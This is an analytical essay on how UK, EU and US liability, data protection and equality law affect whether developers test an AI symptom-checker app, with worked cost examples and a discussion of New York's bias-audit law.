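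The previous Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have gone further. Ministers introduced it in 2022 and replaced it with a revised version in 2023, which fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. The Labour government revived similar rules on automated decisions and research in the 2025 Act but dropped several of the bill's other changes, most of them to rules that require safety work.

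The bill would have replaced impact assessments with a shorter "assessment of high risk processing". An organisation would have had to summarise its purposes, consider whether the processing was necessary, and describe the risks and how it proposed to reduce them. The bill would have removed the duty to seek affected people's views where appropriate, and made it voluntary to consult the ICO about a high risk that the organisation could not reduce. It would also have replaced independent data protection officers with a "senior responsible individual" from the organisation's management, and limited the duty to keep records of processing to high-risk cases.

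Some of these changes would have made little difference to the symptom app. Its use of health data is high-risk, so the developer would still have had to write an assessment and keep records. Losing the independent officer might have mattered more, because someone whose job is to report risks, and whom managers cannot dismiss for doing so, is more likely to tell them that nobody has tested the app on a particular group. The savings would have gone mainly to organisations whose use of data poses little danger, which was the bill's best justification.

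### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after ambassadors examined an earlier text without adopting it, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

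The European Parliament has not agreed on a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a decision in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can start only after Parliament decides, so as of December 2026 the GDPR still applies unchanged.

**Personal data.** The Commission wanted to state that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

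The Council kept the existing definition but added Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar replace names. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. The data would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can identify those people. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR.

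Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and gives the app's developer 50,000 diagnosed cases. If the developer cannot work out who the patients are, it could test the app on those cases without the GDPR's limits on reuse and retention. The patients would have no right to ask the developer what it had done with their records, although they would keep their rights against the hospital. Records of rare illnesses can identify people even without names, so the developer would need to be sure that it could not identify anyone from them. The GDPR would still apply to data about the developer's own users while the developer could link that data to their accounts.

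*Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the underlying idea because organisations in the same chain could disagree about whether a dataset is personal. EDRi expects this to create legal uncertainty. That uncertainty could make testing harder, since a cautious hospital may refuse to share records if it cannot tell which rules apply to the recipient.

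**AI training.** An organisation can use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. AI companies already rely on this rule, but its use for training is disputed. The Commission proposed a new article confirming that they can rely on it. Member states opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but accepted a version in October as Article 88bis. This version covers operating AI systems as well as developing them, so it could also help a developer that wants data for testing.

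Max Schrems's privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the new article would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens in the context of AI. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, so that companies would still have to weigh their interests against other people's and everyone would have a right to object. The narrower reading fits how legitimate interest normally works, but noyb has a point that the article's safeguards refer to duties companies already have.

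A legitimate interest is not enough for health data, which need a further exception. The Council would add one for special category data that end up in an AI system's data incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, excludes data that users type into a system and cases where the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose. A symptom checker fails on both counts. The exception would mostly help companies that train general-purpose models on huge collections of text, while the app's developer would still need explicit consent or another existing exception. (The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on using sensitive data to correct bias.)

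**Automated decisions.** The EU is keeping closer to the old rule than the UK is. Article 22 of its GDPR still prohibits software from making significant decisions alone unless one of the three existing exceptions applies. The main proposed change, to the exception for contracts, would let a bank automate a lending decision even if a human could have made it, provided that the bank used the least intrusive of any equally effective automated methods. The European Parliament committees' joint draft report largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

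EU courts have strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit check that had led a phone company to refuse someone a contract costing €10 a month. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex algorithm does not count as one.

**Access and breach notices.** The Commission's proposal would have let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which could have harmed patients seeking evidence. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a dentist had to give a patient a free first copy of his records, even though he wanted them for a malpractice claim. The Council's May draft would instead let organisations refuse a request if they can show abusive intent, for example because the person offered to withdraw the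 request in return for payment. Under that draft, a patient with a real injury should still be able to get the records.

Companies would also have to report fewer data breaches to regulators. They must currently report any breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the Council's text, Cornelißen reports, they would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. But a missed diagnosis is not a data breach, so neither the current rule nor the Council's text requires the app's developer to report one.

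### When a breach leads to compensation

People can claim compensation under the UK and EU versions of the GDPR if they prove that an organisation broke the rules and that this caused them damage. Courts have had to decide what counts as damage when the claimant has lost no money.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had tracked without their consent. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, which then applied, each person had to show financial loss or distress, and losing control of their data alone was not enough. Lloyd could not recover the same sum for everyone without proving what had happened to each of them.

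The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a breach of data protection law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. But in a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, which had estimated people's political preferences, it ruled that countries cannot require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that a well-founded fear that data will be misused can itself count as damage. National courts still differ on how to apply these rulings. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2024 that loss of control over data was enough on its own, and suggested compensation of about €100 for users whose details had been scraped from Facebook.

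The English Court of Appeal moved closer to the EU position in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). A pension administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses, and a judge had struck out most of the claims because the officers could not show that anyone had opened the letters. The Court of Appeal held that the officers did not need to show this and that their claims did not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Each officer could recover for fear of misuse by proving that they had this fear and that it was objectively well founded.

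The cost of holding test data differs greatly between these approaches. Suppose the app has 200,000 users and a 1% chance each year that their records leak. If every user could claim £750, the expected compensation would be £1.5 million a year, five times the cost of the safety work. If only 2,000 users could prove distress, worth £1,000 each, the expected compensation would be £20,000 a year. Generous compensation for breaches gives a developer a strong reason to protect its data, but also a reason to delete records that could reveal a missed illness.

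Data protection claims can also cover harms that product liability law excludes. An example is the patient who paid £150 for a private doctor because the app ranked her too low for an appointment. She could claim the £150 and compensation for her distress if the surgery had left the ranking to the app without a valid legal basis and this caused her loss. But she would normally have to claim against the surgery. A developer that merely processes data on the surgery's behalf is liable only if it breaks the duties that apply to processors or departs from the surgery's instructions. The claim may therefore compensate her without giving the developer much reason to fix the app.

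### The arguments over loosening

The UK government considered the old rules on automated decisions too complex. It wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles, help businesses innovate and update the law for an economy that uses AI, while keeping protection against unfairness. There is also a safety argument for the reform, since a ban on automation helps no one if people decide more slowly and make more mistakes, and clearer rules on research could help developers find faults.

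Critics in the UK objected that the 2025 Act takes away a default right and gives ministers too much power to redefine the terms on which the remaining protection depends. They also thought the government had missed a chance to improve the safeguards. Their case is strongest where errors are hard to notice. Organisations used to have to justify automation before using it, but now a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has to suspect a mistake and contest it. If few people do so, most errors will stay hidden and *q* will remain low.

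The European Commission says it wants to cut compliance costs and improve competitiveness without weakening protection. But the Council of the EU reported in June 2026 that many member states had repeatedly complained about the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. Without one, it is hard to know whether the savings would come from cutting useless paperwork or from cutting checks that prevent harm.

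Schrems calls the article on AI training "digital expropriation" and expects it to benefit the largest companies, which already hold the most data. Some supporters of reform, by contrast, think the changes no longer go far enough. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council has cut back the legal changes and left more for regulators to interpret, when their strict readings made reform necessary.

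More access to data won't necessarily make developers test more, because the same records can help a company find its app's mistakes or make the app more persuasive. A company with a low *q* has more reason to do the second. In its proposal, the Commission suggested that the balancing of interests should give weight to uses that detect bias or make a system's output accurate and safe. If regulators did this, a developer looking for illnesses its app had missed would find it easier to justify using people's data than one trying to increase sales.

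## Deciding whether to test

A developer that can lawfully obtain all the patient records it needs may still prefer not to test its app. A test could reveal that the app misses an illness while the fault is still cheap to fix, but the results could also help an injured patient prove that the developer knew. This has led some people to argue that liability discourages testing. Their argument has five premises:

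1. Testing creates a record of the faults it finds.
2. Injured people can obtain that record.
3. The record makes them more likely to win.
4. A developer that never tested is harder to sue.
5. The extra compensation is more than the developer saves by finding and fixing the fault.

If any of these is false, the developer still has a reason to test.

### What goes on paper and who can see it

Developers have some control over how much of a test they write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews about how US companies respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers often run the investigations into these attacks, and they frequently told the technical experts not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could see the findings. Increasingly, they asked for no final report. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic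 Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers in the same study also said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities.

These companies did fear creating evidence, but they mostly kept investigating and wrote less down. That also harms safety, because engineers cannot fix a weakness that nobody tells them about. The interviews don't show how common the practice is, and it may be harder to copy in AI testing, because engineers need the test results as data for retraining the system.

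Once a record exists, a court can usually order the developer to hand it over. Companies sometimes try to prevent this by having a lawyer commission the work and then claiming legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers and preparations for litigation out of court. This often fails for routine work. Baker McKenzie's *protecting privilege over forensic incident reports in data breach cases* (2021) describes how a federal court in Washington refused to protect reports on a cyberattack because the company had produced them in the ordinary course of business. English law is similar. In 1979 the House of Lords ordered British Rail to give an internal accident report to the widow of an employee killed in a collision, because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. Routine tests of a symptom app would probably be no easier to protect.

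Few of these records will be read out at a trial. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the vast majority of US injury cases end in dismissal or settlement. But the two sides normally exchange documents before trial, and a damaging test result can raise the price of a settlement. Many patients never suspect the app and so never ask for anything, which protects the developer more than the rarity of trials does.

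A test record can also help the developer. If the app missed few illnesses in 5,000 diagnosed cases, the results are evidence that it was reasonably safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that US courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice. If they do, a developer that followed one would want to prove it. The most damaging record shows a serious fault and no attempt to fix it.

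### Whether ignorance is a defence

Suppose £100,000 of the £300,000 spent on safety work pays for testing and the other £200,000 for fixing what the tests find. If every injured patient sues and the court can establish all the facts, the developer's yearly cost depends on how the law treats a developer that doesn't know about its system's faults.

| Rule | Doesn't test | Tests and fixes the fault | Tests but leaves the fault |
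|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | £0 | £300,000 | £1,100,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | £1,000,000 | £300,000 | £1,100,000 |
| Strict liability | £1,000,000 | £700,000 | £1,100,000 |

If courts consider only what the developer knew, not testing is the cheapest choice. Making claims easier to win would not change this, because a developer that doesn't test owes nothing whatever the value of *q*. Under the other two rules, a developer that skips the test pays £1 million, so testing and fixing is cheaper.

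Under English negligence law, liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, while the EU's product liability directive imposes strict liability. Neither excuses a developer for choosing not to test. In the US, that choice can also count against the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that failing to red-team a system, which means searching it for flaws in a structured way before release, can be evidence of carelessness, especially if the industry regards red-teaming as best practice.

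Not testing can still help a developer in practice, because a patient suing over an untested app has to show what a test would have found. Her lawyers may need to hire an expert, obtain the right version of the app and find enough diagnosed cases to run through it. The EU directive presumes a product is defective if its developer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to, but a developer that never tested would probably escape this presumption, because a court can only order it to hand over evidence it has.

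The EU's development risks defence gives little protection to a developer that chose not to test its product, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the fault. If testing a diagnostic app on cases with known diagnoses would have exposed a fault, the fault was discoverable even if the developer never ran the test. A defence based on the developer's own knowledge would reward it for avoiding tests.

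The defence could discourage developers from inventing testing techniques that reveal faults existing methods cannot. A developer that finds such a fault would struggle to argue that nobody could have found it, so it may lose a defence that rivals who did not do the research keep.

### Shavell's model of learning about risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how these rules affect the decision to find out about a risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, restate and extend his results. In the model, a potential injurer does not know whether an accident would cause a little damage or a lot, and can find out before deciding how careful to be. In Shavell's version, the injurer has no insurance and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average costs.

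Under strict liability, such an injurer makes the socially best decision about whether to find out, because it pays for both the information and the harm. Under negligence, it has a strong reason to find out if courts treat failing to do so as careless in itself. But if courts require only the precautions that made sense given what it knew, finding out can leave it worse off.

Suppose courts expect a developer that knows nothing about a risk to spend £100,000 on general precautions. A test would show that the risk is either slight, requiring only £20,000, or serious, requiring £300,000. If the two results are equally likely, the developer will spend £160,000 on average after testing, £60,000 more than without the test. It meets the required standard and owes no compensation whether or not it tests, so the injuries that better precautions would prevent don't affect its decision.

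A negligence rule can also lead companies to investigate too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite another 1992 article, by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, which found that companies may spend more on information than it is worth to society, because companies that meet the standard of care do not have to pay for the harm they still cause.

Even under strict liability, insurance can discourage a developer from testing its app. A developer that insures before testing pays a premium based on the average risk, while one that tests first may learn that its app is unusually dangerous and face a much higher premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, for a risk-averse company, the fear of a higher premium can outweigh the savings from better-chosen precautions. They also describe an insurance policy that solves this problem by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to those who discover that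 they are dangerous and take the extra care required. The policy works only if the insurer can observe that care. Their model assumes that it can, and also that courts make no mistakes.

### When the record costs more than the fix saves

With *q* at 0.6 under the EU directive, the example developer paid £600,000 a year without the safety work and £540,000 with it. But suppose the test report lists illnesses that the app still misses after the fix, and this helps the remaining patients win, raising *q* to 0.8. The developer then pays £620,000 a year with the safety work, £20,000 more than if it had not tested.

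So liability can discourage testing even when the law doesn't excuse ignorance, but in this example it does so only if the record raises *q* above 0.75.

The risk is greater for an app that people already use, because patients injured before the test can also rely on its results. If 20 people were injured in the previous year and the report raised their recovery of damages from 60% to 80%, the developer would owe them another £200,000. Even if the report did not help any future patients claim damages, the developer would need more than three years of its £60,000 annual savings to cover that sum. Testing before release avoids this problem because nobody has been injured yet.

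### When developers must publish what they find

A developer that has to publish a bad test result can also lose customers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares a duty to publish with a right to stay silent. In the paper's model, each company sells a different product and can pay to learn how dangerous it is, at a cost that varies between companies. Consumers know the average danger but cannot tell whether a silent company has tested. The state cannot order the right amount of testing because it does not know each company's testing costs.

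The analysis begins with companies that owe no compensation. Suppose users think a symptom app is equally likely to cause £2 or £5 of harm per user, so they will pay £3.50 less for it than for a harmless one. If the developer must publish its test results, it can charge £1.50 more if the test shows £2 of harm, but must charge £1.50 less if it shows £5. If the app has 200,000 users whatever the result, the gains and losses cancel out on average, so the developer has no reason to pay £100,000 for a test.

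If the developer is allowed to stay silent, it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. The test then brings in an extra £300,000 half the time, or £150,000 on average, so the developer runs it. Users will treat silence with some suspicion, but they can't assume the worst because some silent companies never tested. In the full model, where companies can also adjust their sales, testing has some value even when they must publish the result, but always less than when they can stay silent.

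Either policy can be better for society, because a duty to publish lets consumers learn of dangers that companies have found, while a right to silence leads more companies to test their products and produces more good news. The same is true under negligence, because companies in the model take proper care and so never have to pay damages. Under strict liability, the choice of policy makes no difference, because consumers expect full compensation and so don't care how dangerous the product is, and the price reflects whatever the company has learned.

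That result depends on *q* being one. A bad test result will still put off a patient who expects to recover only 60% of her losses, because she bears the rest herself. The lower *q* is, the more a duty to publish can discourage testing, so strict liability and disclosure rules are complements. Polinsky and Shavell add that if users can reduce the danger themselves, a strictly liable company that does not have to compensate careless users has a reason to publish even bad results.

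### Remedies and what they cost victims

Legislators could require tests, keep the results out of court or protect developers that report faults. The figures below again assume that *q* is 0.6 without a damaging test record and 0.8 with one. The last two columns show what happens if the developer chooses the cheapest option.

| Rule | Cost of skipping the test | Cost of testing and fixing | Cost of testing and leaving the fault | Injuries | Harm left uncompensated |
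|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can use the report | £600,000 | £620,000 | £900,000 | 20 | £400,000 |
| Skipping the test also raises *q* to 0.8 | £800,000 | £620,000 | £900,000 | 8 | £80,000 |
| The report is privileged | £600,000 | £540,000 | £700,000 | 8 | £160,000 |
| Reporting the fault gives full immunity | £600,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 | 20 | £1,000,000 |

**A duty to test** disadvantages victims the least, because they keep access to the results. It could work through the EU directive's existing presumption against products that break mandatory safety rules. Polinsky and Shavell note that if regulators could control testing perfectly, a duty to publish would no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to control it that well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier, and mattress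 makers to test for fire but not for toxic smoke.

A regulator could similarly require the symptom app to pass a fixed set of cases that omits the illness that matters. Victims would then be worse off if courts treated a pass as proof that the app was safe. The timing of tests matters too. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites METR, an independent evaluator, which argues that testing the most advanced models shortly before public release is inadequate because they can be dangerous during development and internal use.

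**Privilege for test reports.** In the example, privilege removes the developer's reason not to test and prevents 12 injuries, but the eight people who are still injured lose evidence that would have helped them win. The result also depends on the privilege's scope. If it covered the app's ordinary logs and *q* fell to 0.4 whether or not the developer tested, skipping the safety work would cost the developer £400,000 and doing it would cost £460,000, so all 20 people would be injured, as they would be without privilege.

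Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise for investigations of cyberattacks. Companies could keep their investigation materials confidential without involving lawyers, but would have to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. For the app, this might mean protecting engineers' frank emails about a fault while giving patients the miss rates. This approach would work only if the required facts were detailed enough to prove a claim.

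**Protection for developers that report faults.** If reporting a fault gave full immunity, the developer in the example would spend £100,000 on finding the fault, report it and leave it in place, and the injured patients would receive nothing. Making immunity conditional on fixing the fault would give the developer a reason to do so, but patients injured before the fix would still lose their claims.

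*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) favours voluntary, anonymised reporting to a government database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. It also recommends that governments change liability and court disclosure rules so that companies don't gain by hiding or destroying data about incidents, but it opposes blanket immunity for companies that meet a standard. (The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which would find such data useful.) Anonymous reports disadvantage victims little if courts can still obtain the original records. But they may not help a particular patient much, because she could not tell from the database that her own app was at fault.

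The Closed Claims Project, another of their examples, took nothing from victims. It pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice that, according to Trout and colleagues, helped to reduce deaths sharply. But its data covered only cases in which someone had already made a claim.

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that don't, but *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that this creates no new liability for the harm itself. The paper proposes that developers that keep their methods closed should have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. This would help victims but give developers with bad results another reason to fear reports.

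**Independent testers.** A developer cannot prevent a record by declining to test if someone else tests its product. Suppose outside researchers find the app's fault at their own expense, and their report to the developer raises *q* to 0.8. Leaving the fault would cost the developer £800,000 a year, while fixing it would cost £520,000, including compensation for the remaining injuries. Patients would also have evidence that the developer did not control.

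Researchers may hesitate to test an app if its developer can sue them or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting them from both if they test in good faith and follow disclosed rules. Developers could offer much of this protection now by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate. This would take almost nothing away from victims, who could still bring the same claims against the developer. Even with permission, though, outsiders rarely have thousands of diagnosed cases to test an app on.

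## Testing for discrimination

A developer can test its app thoroughly and still not notice that it serves one ethnic group badly. Suppose the symptom app misses a serious illness in 10% of the patients who have it, but in 20% of those from one ethnic group. If that group makes up 5% of the test patients with the illness, the overall miss rate is 10.5%, and nothing looks wrong. The developer needs ethnicity data to find the gap, and data protection law restricts that data. Equality law affects how much the results could cost the developer or its customers.

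### What a patient has to prove

Under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, a service provider discriminates indirectly if it applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone and this puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The claimant must face that disadvantage herself, and the provider has a defence if it can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Race, which includes ethnic origins, is a protected characteristic. The practice here would be relying on the app's assessment of symptoms, and the disadvantage would be a higher chance that the app misses a serious illness. Even a patient whom the app advised correctly could argue that she ran that higher risk, though she would probably receive little compensation.

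She does not have to explain why the app does worse for her group. In 2017 the Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often than others. Nobody could identify the reason, and the court held that the candidates did not have to. This matters for AI because even the developer may not know why its system makes more mistakes with some people. Since January 2024, section 19A has also let people outside the group claim if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage.

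The provider can try to justify the gap. Giving patients quick advice is a legitimate aim, but saving money alone is not. The app must also be a proportionate way to achieve that aim, which depends largely on the alternatives. A surgery that compared several apps and chose the one with the smallest gap would have a good argument, while one that never asked about error rates would struggle to show that nothing fairer was available.

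But the provider needs a justification only if the patient can first show a disadvantage. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* explain that the burden of proof starts with the claimant. Once she has established facts that, without any other explanation, point to a breach, section 136 shifts the burden to the provider. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that the Act had not changed this order, according to the training company At Work Partnership. The claimant in that case was a postman whom Royal Mail had turned down for other jobs. Royal Mail did not call the managers who rejected him as witnesses, but the court held that the tribunal did not have to infer discrimination from their absence.

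A patient usually knows only what the app told her, and one missed illness does not show a pattern. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove the system was fair, but only once a worker had shown that women earned less on average. The ruling therefore helps only claimants who already have statistics, and a patient has none if nobody has compared the app's miss rates between groups.

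Even a claimant with statistics may recover little. She normally has six months to bring a claim about a service, compared with three years for an injury. If the provider did not intend to discriminate, the county court must consider other remedies, such as a declaration, before it awards damages.

### Why the claim is usually against the surgery

If a patient uses the app through her surgery, she would normally sue the surgery, because it is the service provider. Similarly, when facial recognition software supplied by Microsoft failed to recognise an Uber Eats courier and he could not log in to work, he brought his claim against Uber. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the software was worse at recognising black faces. She said the courier could not have afforded the case without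 the EHRC's support.

The developer is directly liable if it offers the app to the public itself. If it only supplies the app to a surgery, its main risk under the Act is section 112, which forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate. A developer that has measured the gap and keeps selling the app might breach that section, while one that has never tested for it can say it did not know. Negligence law gives much less protection to a developer that avoids testing.

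The surgery has neither the model nor enough patients to test it. Suppose 20 of its patients from the affected group have had the illness, and the app missed it in four. If the app's true miss rate for this group were 10%, the same as for everyone else, four or more misses would still occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the surgery could not tell whether the app was worse for this group. If the app had missed the illness in 50 of 250 such patients, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Only the developer, or a large hospital group, is likely to have that many cases.

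The public sector equality duty, which applies before anyone suffers harm, also requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It covers private organisations when they carry out public functions, as a surgery does when it treats NHS patients.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty.

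The ruling puts indirect pressure on developers, because public bodies that take it seriously will refuse to buy systems whose error rates they cannot check. However, enforcing the duty requires someone to bring a judicial review, and claimants cannot get damages for a breach. In its 2022 guidance on the subject, the EHRC warned that many organisations "may not know they could be breaking equality law".

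### Using ethnicity data lawfully

Ethnicity is special category data, so the developer must meet a specific legal condition before it can compare ethnic groups. In the UK, the obvious one is the equality-monitoring condition in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. It lets an organisation use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without consent if it needs the data to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, so that this equality can be promoted or maintained.

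The organisation cannot rely on the condition if it uses the data to make decisions about a particular person, or if the use is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. It must stop using someone's data within a reasonable time if they ask in writing, and it must have a written policy on how it protects the data and when it deletes the data.

The condition also covers data on ethnicity more clearly than data on diagnoses. Read literally, it allows developers to use health data to compare people in different states of health, not people of different ethnicities. The developer may therefore need to rely on another condition to use the diagnoses, such as the ones for research or explicit consent. No rule forbids the test, but a cautious lawyer would check several rules before approving it.

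These limits also affect how the developer can fix the gap. It could not use ethnicity data gathered for monitoring to change an individual patient's advice. If it asked users their ethnicity and openly applied a different threshold to each group, someone might claim direct discrimination, which the Act does not let a provider justify in the case of race. Retraining the app on more cases from the affected group carries less legal risk.

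In the EU, Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. A symptom checker will usually be high-risk, because software that informs diagnosis normally needs outside certification as a medical device. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the special category data, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The ban on sharing protects patients but makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

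The 2026 regulation amending the AI Act moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, but the final text kept the requirement that it be strictly necessary. The same regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to examine their data for bias, so for now the Act allows the app's developer to look for the gap but does not require it to.

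Developers may be legally allowed to use data on ethnicity to test for discrimination but still not have it. Many users will decline to give their ethnicity, especially to a company they do not know, and hospital records are often incomplete. Privacy rules can make the shortage worse. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, at least sometimes, "the more you minimise the data, the more bias you create".

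### When comparing groups pays

Like any test that finds a fault, a test that finds a gap creates evidence for claimants. In equality law it can also weaken the provider's defence, because a provider can hardly call a gap proportionate if its own report describes an affordable way to close it. But the report may be the provider's best evidence of justification if it shows that closing the gap would cost far more than the harm the gap does, or would make the app worse for everyone.

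Suppose the developer sells the app directly to the public, so it faces the claims itself, and the gap causes £400,000 of harm a year. Comparing the groups costs £40,000 a year, and closing the gap costs another £100,000. If nobody has compared the groups, hardly any patient can show a pattern, and *q* for this harm is 0.05. If the developer has the results and does nothing, *q* is 0.6.

Looser data rules might cut the cost of the comparison to £10,000. A stronger equality duty might raise *q* for an untested app to 0.3, for example by making a court presume a disadvantage when the provider has not tested for one.

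| Rules | Doesn't compare groups | Compares and closes the gap | Compares and leaves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | £20,000 | £140,000 | £280,000 |
| Looser data rules | £20,000 | £110,000 | £250,000 |
| Stronger equality duty | £120,000 | £140,000 | £280,000 |
| Both | £120,000 | £110,000 | £250,000 |

Under the current rules, the developer saves £120,000 a year by not testing for a gap, although society would gain £260,000 if the developer found and closed it. Looser data rules alone would not change the developer's choice, because even if testing were free, closing the gap would cost £100,000, while not testing costs only £20,000. The stronger duty alone is not enough either, because it does not raise *q* above 0.35. With both reforms, finding and closing the gap costs the developer less than not testing.

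A strong duty to test can also do harm if developers cannot lawfully get enough ethnicity data. A developer in that position would have to pay £120,000 a year for not running the test, so it might withdraw the app instead. The people whom the app currently advises well would then lose that advice.

If the developer sells only to surgeries, they face the claims. Unless its contracts or the law make it share the cost, the developer pays nothing for not knowing about the gap and would skip the comparison in every row of the table. Surgeries could still give it a reason to test by refusing to buy. If 500 surgeries each pay £2,000 a year, spending £140,000 to find and close the gap is worthwhile if the developer would otherwise lose more than 70 of them. This ignores what it would save by not serving them.

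### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it gives them an above-average score.

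The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, but publishing it may expose the employer to claims under other laws.

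Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other criterion, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply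 to them. One said it avoided using such tools for jobs in New York.

The results employers published were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may consider a fine safer than publishing evidence that could be used in a lawsuit. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

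This is close to what Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts when companies may stay silent. New York requires publication, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so many can stay silent in practice.

Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger sample of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is consistent with the more favourable earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is low. All the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

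Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had if every unknown applicant belonged to it. For 70% of the ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. They acknowledged that this assumption was extreme, and when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

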